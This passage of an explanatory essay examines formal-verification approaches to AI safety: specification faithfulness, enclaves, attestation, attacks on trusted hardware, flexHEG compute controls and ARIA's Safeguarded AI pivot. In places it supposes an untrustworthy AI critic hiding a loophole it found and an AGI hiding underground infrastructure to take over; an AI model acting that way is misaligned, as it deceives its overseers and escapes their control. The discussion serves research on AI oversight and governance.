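A more worrying failure occurs when the specification copies a mistake in the program. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to write specifications for 903 faulty programs. The models saw each program and a plain-language description of what it should do, but were not told about the faults. A faithful specification should make verification fail. For each model, the researchers could confirm that the specification was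 faithful for only about a quarter of the programs. With GPT-5.5, 33 faulty programs passed verification, and in 27 of those the specification followed the program's wrong behaviour. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning mode and could not classify about a third of GPT-5.5's results, so current systems may do considerably better. But the danger remains when one AI writes the program, the specification and the proof, because the same misunderstanding can make all three agree.

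Using something people have already written as the specification avoids that danger but can leave other gaps. Anthropic and Theorem used existing fuzz tests as the specifications for their proofs about 123 libraries. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, object that such a test usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order. They built a small library for opening a stream of data, reading from it and closing it. The test reads only once, and one can prove that it never crashes. But if the stream holds 64 bytes and a user reads 40 bytes twice, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end, because the library compares each request with the stream's total length instead of with what is left.

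Lim and colleagues propose a test that can convert its input into any sequence of calls the library's rules allow. A proof about that test would cover every program that follows those rules. They have published such tests for 29 libraries as challenges for AI provers, because arbitrarily long sequences make the proofs harder. This is an improvement, but someone still has to establish the library's rules. Lim and colleagues used AI agents to extract them from code and documentation, then checked the results by hand.

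### Testing a specification

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that reviewing and testing specifications matters more now that AI writes proofs. A simple test is whether a specification rejects programs known to be wrong. Ma and colleagues required each of their reference specifications to reject the original faulty code, then checked whether it also rejected slightly altered versions of the correct code. Trying the program that always returns an empty list would have exposed the flaw in the first sorting specification at once.

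Being able to attempt proofs with little effort also helps people write specifications. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers used AI agents to verify a small operating system. They sometimes asked an agent to prove a rough specification they expected to be wrong, then used the places where the proof failed to find tricky cases they had overlooked.

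Other gaps come from the request itself. Lahiri gives the example of asking a program to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want to keep one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or drop any number that occurred twice (1, 3, 4). A tool called TiCoder looks for inputs for which the plausible programs give different outputs and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

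The method depends on a user who can recognise the right answer. Anybody can do that for a list of five numbers, but it is much harder to judge whether a plan for a national grid is acceptable or a persuasive argument was manipulative. AI judges are not yet a safe substitute, since Agarwal and colleagues found that one missed 26% of the faults that their tests caught.

The AI that searches for counterexamples may also be untrustworthy. People can check any counterexample it reports, so even a hostile AI can be a useful critic. But if it reports none, they have learned little, because it may have found a loophole and hidden it. Ammann therefore wants AI to help human experts with these texts rather than take over the work, and wants people to be able to audit the result.

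### Who chooses the specification?

Even if people found every gap in a specification, they could still disagree about what it should require. A proof that a grid controller keeps the yearly chance of a blackout below 1% doesn't settle whether 1% is low enough, or whose electricity should be cut first in a shortage. Engineers can describe the options, but the people who would lose power have a claim to be heard.

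Ammann's plan for ARIA treats this as a separate research problem. It funds research on how affected groups can deliberate about acceptable risks, and on bargaining methods for combining preferences that conflict or that people can only partly express. Its stated aim is to produce specifications close to what the affected public would endorse on reflection. This standard is demanding, and a theorem cannot show that a specification meets it.

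Formal specifications do have one political advantage, because they make the rule explicit. Ammann contrasts this with training a model on a written constitution, where it isn't clear how the text affects what the model does. A regulator, a rival company and a campaign group can all examine a verified system's rule and check its proof.

Few people can read formal logic, and even specialists can struggle to check a specification that rests on thousands of lines of definitions. ARIA is funding tools that translate between ordinary language and formal text and point out hidden assumptions. Such tools would make public scrutiny more realistic, but readers who rely on a translation have to trust the person or program that produced it.

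Somebody also has to decide who may change the rules. Omohundro would leave the list of permitted DNA sequences to a biosafety board, and he and Tegmark would have machines enforce voting procedures for amending contracts. But a machine can't verify that the right people have a vote, and whoever appoints the board can change what counts as safe without invalidating any of the proofs.

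## Could machines be made to refuse whatever carries no proof?

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs machines that enforce a rule even against their owners, and it needs them nearly everywhere that an ordinary machine could do serious harm. For example, even a perfect list of permitted DNA sequences does not protect against a synthesiser whose owner has opened the case and disconnected the part that checks orders against it.

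### Enclaves, sensors and erased keys

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a chip that keeps its own cryptographic keys. The main processor can have the enclave sign or decrypt data, but it can't read the keys. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that Apple builds an enclave into all its products, including its watches, and that Intel offers something similar called SGX. In a DNA synthesiser, an enclave could release an order to the pumps only after checking the board's signature on it.

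To stop people from bypassing the enclave, Tegmark and Omohundro would surround it with sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. A precise contract would state when the device must warn the rest of its network and when it must erase its keys (zeroisation).

Zeroisation protects secrets well. When a thief opens a device, it erases its keys, and the encrypted data inside becomes unreadable. But a synthesiser with no keys still has pumps and chemicals, and a skilled person might run them with a home-made controller. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore suggest that some machines should destroy dangerous materials or burn out their own components when they detect an intruder.

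They acknowledge that this gives attackers another way to do damage. If shaking a power grid's controllers makes them destroy themselves, an attacker can shut down the grid without breaking into them. False alarms would be expensive too. If each of 100,000 chips in a data centre has one false alarm every 1,000 years on average, about 100 chips will destroy themselves every year. Less sensitive sensors would reduce these losses but make an intruder's work easier.

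Tegmark and Omohundro would like a proof that a device detects every physically possible attack, and they list this among their problems for future research. Such a proof would need a sound model of everything an attacker could do to a physical object, which is much harder to write than a model of the program inside it.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

The fifth challenge in Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique concerned a synthesiser that comes with a valid proof that it can't make harmful DNA. He asked how a buyer could know that the proof applies to the actual machine, since its circuits might differ from the design because of a manufacturing defect or a deliberate back door. To rule this out, the buyer would need detailed design documents and the skill to take the machine apart down to its smallest components, and giving people that much access would create its own security risks.

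The problem is worse for an online service, because the customer never sees the machine. Dickson concluded that proofs about real systems would need intensive, continuous physical inspection to support them, and that AI companies were unlikely to allow it.

Nora Ammann replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system. The usual technique is remote attestation, which works roughly as follows:

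1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the machine loads a program, the chip computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The customer sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs this number together with the fingerprint. The random number prevents a dishonest machine from replaying an old answer.
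4. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program in the proof.

If everything matches, the customer has good evidence that a remote machine loaded the verified program. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the system in AMD's server processors, warns that attestation shows which code a machine loaded but not whether the code is correct. A formal proof can show that it is correct, so the two techniques complement each other.

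The customer still has to trust AMD, its firmware and the cryptography. According to the primer, the customer must also trust whoever has the machine not to attack it physically. That is reasonable for a hospital renting computers from a large cloud company, but in Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, the person who has the machine may be the one the rule is supposed to stop.

### How existing chips have fared

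In 2025 researchers published TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two practical attacks on enclaves in current processors. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both require physical access, because the attacker has to install a device between the computer's memory and its sockets. Both exploit a weakness in how these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can learn something without breaking the encryption. Fixing this weakness means changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, which a software update can't do.

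In one case the attackers obtained a key that Intel's system uses to certify attestations. Such a theft undermines the answer to Dickson, because someone with the right key can sign a false statement that a machine is running the verified program.

*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in well-guarded data centres are harder to attack physically, but guards and locked doors don't help against an attack through software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys on one generation of AMD server chips. With that secret, an attacker could make an insecure chip pass for one with the latest security updates.

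The AMD primer treats the 2025 attacks as confirmation that physical attacks belong outside the design's security guarantees. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that designers should extend the guarantees to cover them. AMD's position may suit most cloud customers, but a machine that has to restrain its owner needs protection against physical attacks.

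None of these chips came with a proof that its hardware resists every attack, so their failures don't refute a proposal for hardware that has such a proof. But they are a warning that a model of a chip can easily omit something an attacker can reach.

### A guarantee processor for every AI chip

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a design for AI chips intended to meet the harder requirement. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, came up with the concept. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report that ARIA commissioned, develops it. Each AI chip, or small group of them, would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything going in or out would pass through the guarantee processor, whose design would be open for anyone to examine.

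Suppose several countries agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model without approval, and a company trains one on 50,000 chips. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its chip performs and signs the count. The processors combine their counts and issue one signed statement that the total is below the limit. Rival countries can then check that the company kept to the agreement without learning the exact total or anything about the model.

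The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as by stopping a training run that passes the limit. The proof checker that Tegmark and Omohundro want on every GPU would fit naturally there. If somebody tampered with the enclosure, a separate system would erase the keys and could permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep the two systems apart so that nobody can trigger the second remotely. This reduces the danger that attackers will use self-destruction as a weapon, although someone at the machine could still set it off.

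In April 2025 this was still only a design. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but thought it could take several years to reach a very high standard of physical security and write the verification protocols. They also noted that no existing standard for tamper protection suited AI chips.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building new chips, but also simpler ways to start, such as adding hardware to existing chips or changing only their firmware or software. An early version might use a server's network card as the guarantee processor and rely on locks, seals and security cameras. This would give some evidence of how companies use their chips, but it would be a weak defence against a government determined to cheat.

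### What inspectors would still have to check

Zero-knowledge proofs could let customers of an online service check which model produced an answer without relying on a chip's secret keys or seeing the model itself. The company would publish a cryptographic commitment to its model, which fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. It would then attach to each answer a proof that this model produced it from the customer's prompt. Ammann also suggests using zero-knowledge proofs between parties that don't trust each other, for instance to show that a computing cluster stayed below an agreed limit.

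The main obstacle has been speed. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for an eight-billion-parameter model on a single processor core. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 21 hours. In August 2026 the startup Attestable announced that it had made such proofs practical. Its first version handles up to 16,000 tokens and requires the model to do its largest calculations with whole numbers. Attestable describes both limits as temporary.

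Even a fast zero-knowledge proof shows only where an answer came from. It doesn't show that the model is safe, or that the machine did nothing else at the same time, such as sending a copy of the prompt to somebody. Enforcing a rule that forbids an activity therefore requires some control over the hardware.

That hardware could contain a back door from the start. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which somebody adds a hidden capacitor to a chip during manufacture. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a way in. Attestation wouldn't reveal this, because the program's fingerprint and the chip's signature would both be genuine. They propose protected factories, reliable records of where each chip has been, and designs that make dangerous flaws easier to see.

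Petrie and colleagues propose that rival states take some of the finished components apart and compare them with the published design. If 1% of the chips have a back door and the inspectors can always recognise it, a random sample of 300 will include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. If 10 chips in a million are altered, the same sample will include one only 0.3% of the time. That detection rate may be good enough for limits on training, since ten altered chips can't train a frontier model, but it isn't for DNA synthesisers, because one altered machine could cause a disaster.

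Dickson was therefore right that proofs about physical machines can't replace inspection, but he overestimated how much inspection they would need. If the seals and attestation work, inspectors can focus on factories and samples instead of continuously examining every machine in use.

Ammann now treats the problem as unsolved. In her 2026 plan for ARIA, she writes that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it." She wants regulators and other companies to be able to rely on proofs they didn't produce, and says that zero-knowledge proofs, secure hardware and supply-chain security all need further work before they can support this.

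### Machines outside the scheme

A verified server protects its owner even if no other machine has a proof, but a GPU that refuses unproven programs protects other people only if those who want to run such programs can't find a GPU that accepts them. Most of the difficulty with coverage comes from restrictions like the GPU's.

Tegmark and Omohundro were aware of the problem of openly available AI. They recount how the weights of a Meta language model leaked within a week after the company gave them to academic researchers, and how an anonymous hacker quickly turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT", whose goal was to destroy humanity. They argue that politics and corporate policy can't prevent this, so hardware has to. But their argument assumes that a malicious user has to run the model on compliant hardware, and people already own many machines that aren't compliant.

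Omohundro acknowledged this in his 2024 comments on Dickson's critique. He wrote that the safest course would be not to create AI at all. The next best options, in order, would be a pause long enough to build safe infrastructure, confining powerful AI to a few regulated government laboratories, and tight controls on GPUs and data centres. But he thought that "all those ships have already sailed." One of Meta's openly released models could run on a $90 Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card.

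How much uncontrolled hardware matters depends on the danger. A small open model on a cheap computer can't do what a frontier model does in a data centre. If 1% of AI chips escape control, their owners may still lack enough computing power to train a frontier model. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEG could govern only the AI development that uses the most computing power. They also propose encrypting new models to run only on approved devices, which would make it harder for powerful models to spread but wouldn't restrict models that anyone can already download.

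A chip also can't determine how people will use its results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI that searches a computer system for security holes. The computation may be the same whether the user wants to repair the holes or exploit them.

Hidden facilities are another gap. A commenter on Dickson's post said that an AGI trying to take over could build its own infrastructure underground or off the planet, using machines that make more machines. Omohundro agreed that an AI hiding itself was potentially a huge issue. He wrote that he had designs for an end state that would guarantee peace and abundance, but that they required all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure. He thought the period before that would be the most dangerous, and warned elsewhere that the transition might involve "great hardship and loss of life."

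He hoped that sensors could help find hidden AIs. Countries might accept a worldwide sensor network if proofs guaranteed that it would report only specified situations and keep everything else private. But he added he didn't yet understand the dynamics very well. Such a network would also find only what its designers know how to specify and detect.

Petrie and colleagues rely on more familiar methods. They would monitor every relevant chip factory, register powerful chips in an international database, reward whistleblowers and use intelligence agencies to look for stockpiles. This is a realistic account of what enforcement would take, and most of it is ordinary arms control. Formal proofs would do little to find unapproved machines, though they could make the approved ones more trustworthy.

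### Who would control the rules?

A single infrastructure for all AI would give enormous power to whoever could change its rules. Tegmark and Omohundro warn about regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the officials who regulate them. They write that no amount of technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government and take over the world. They also want provable rules for governance, but present this as a problem for other researchers.

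Hardware enforcement would also remove some protections that people have under ordinary law. Tegmark and Omohundro see an advantage in machines that can't break their contracts, since no court has to threaten sanctions. But courts also make exceptions, and people sometimes break an unjust law and persuade others to change it. If a government built a rule into every chip to block software it disliked, nobody could break the rule and then argue for changing it.

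Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide system for controlling computing power would have "significant potential for abuse." Their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule, which would make it hard for any one of them to use the system for its own political ends. They also offer a milder version, in which the chips verify claims about their use but never block anything. They argue that this version would give governments no new coercive power.

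Shared control has its own risks. In one version of the design, a chip stops working unless it installs an update every few months. If each update needs signatures from five of seven states, no single state can impose a rule, but any three can block updates, which could eventually stop every chip in the system.

States might also leave the agreement, since any country that can make chips could start producing ordinary ones again. In a simple model of this choice by Petrie and colleagues, states would stay if they had at most a 75% chance of winning the race after breaking the agreement, believed that uncoordinated development had at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and valued victory at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

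Such a result is easy to check. Suppose the agreement is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. If victory is worth 1.5, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so a state would be almost indifferent. If victory is worth 2, breaking the agreement is worth 1.35, and the state would leave. The conclusion depends heavily on how dangerous leaders believe AI to be, which a chip cannot determine.

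### Would the law require a proof?

Tegmark and Omohundro want governments to require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to make it refuse code that lacks a proof of compliance. Existing law requires much less. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't require a formal proof for any of these.

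Other fields provide partial precedents. The highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, requires formal verification of a product's design. But manufacturers usually choose which level to aim for, and few choose the highest. Aviation regulators accept formal proofs in place of some software tests but don't require them. So regulators can evaluate formal proofs, at least for conventional systems with requirements that engineers know how to state.

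Petrie and colleagues recommend starting with hardware. Governments could add location checks or tamper protection to their export controls, or require tamper protection and attestation when they buy chips for high-security work. Such rules would create a market for secure chips long before anyone could write a law requiring proof that an AI is safe. Someone would first have to develop the missing standards for tamper protection.

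### What happened to ARIA's gatekeeper

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the best test so far of whether the wider plan can win support. When it began in 2024 under Dalrymple, it aimed first to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in critical industries under mathematical safety guarantees. It would then use that success to build agreement on deploying powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's proposals before they take effect.

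The programme originally had three parts. One would build mathematical tools, another would develop AI that could use them, and a third would apply the results to problems such as balancing energy networks and planning clinical trials. ARIA set aside £18 million for the AI work and intended to give the money to a single non-profit organisation. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

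In November 2025 ARIA cancelled that part of the programme shortly before the application deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help. He had told colleagues that ARIA would probably select none of the applicants, and the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead.

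This decision doesn't count against formal methods, because Dalrymple expected ordinary AI companies to produce models that could write proofs, and the proofs AI systems wrote during 2026 support his judgement. The next change was a bigger setback for the original plan.

In 2026 ARIA dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus. The programme, which Ammann now directs, had aimed to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That aim partly depended on the hypothesis that developers might not make the most dangerous kinds of AI openly available, which ARIA concluded had proved false. A gatekeeper can check what an AI does only if people have to use the gatekeeper, and anyone with a copy of the model can run it without one.

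Dalrymple became a technical adviser when Ammann took over. In her May 2026 plan, Ammann states that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. Her assessment of the gatekeeper concerns politics and timing, and nobody has shown that one is technically impossible. But the assessment is significant evidence against relying on universal enforcement, because it comes from people who strongly favoured the idea and had public money to promote it.

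Cybersecurity avoids much of the coverage problem because each verified component protects its users regardless of what other people install. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. It would protect the connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly use the internet for messages that once travelled along dedicated wires. Kathleen Fisher, who led DARPA's HACMS programme, has since become ARIA's chief executive.

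Results from the physical applications are still preliminary. One team, working on pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the chains. It is now looking to build and test systems with industrial partners. This work is useful preparation for a verified AI controller, but it doesn't yet show that one works.

The cybersecurity work should provide a clearer test. Under Ammann, the programme is inviting teams to build security-critical software ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack each system they produce. ARIA has not yet announced the teams it selected in the first round. The whole programme is due to end in late 2027.
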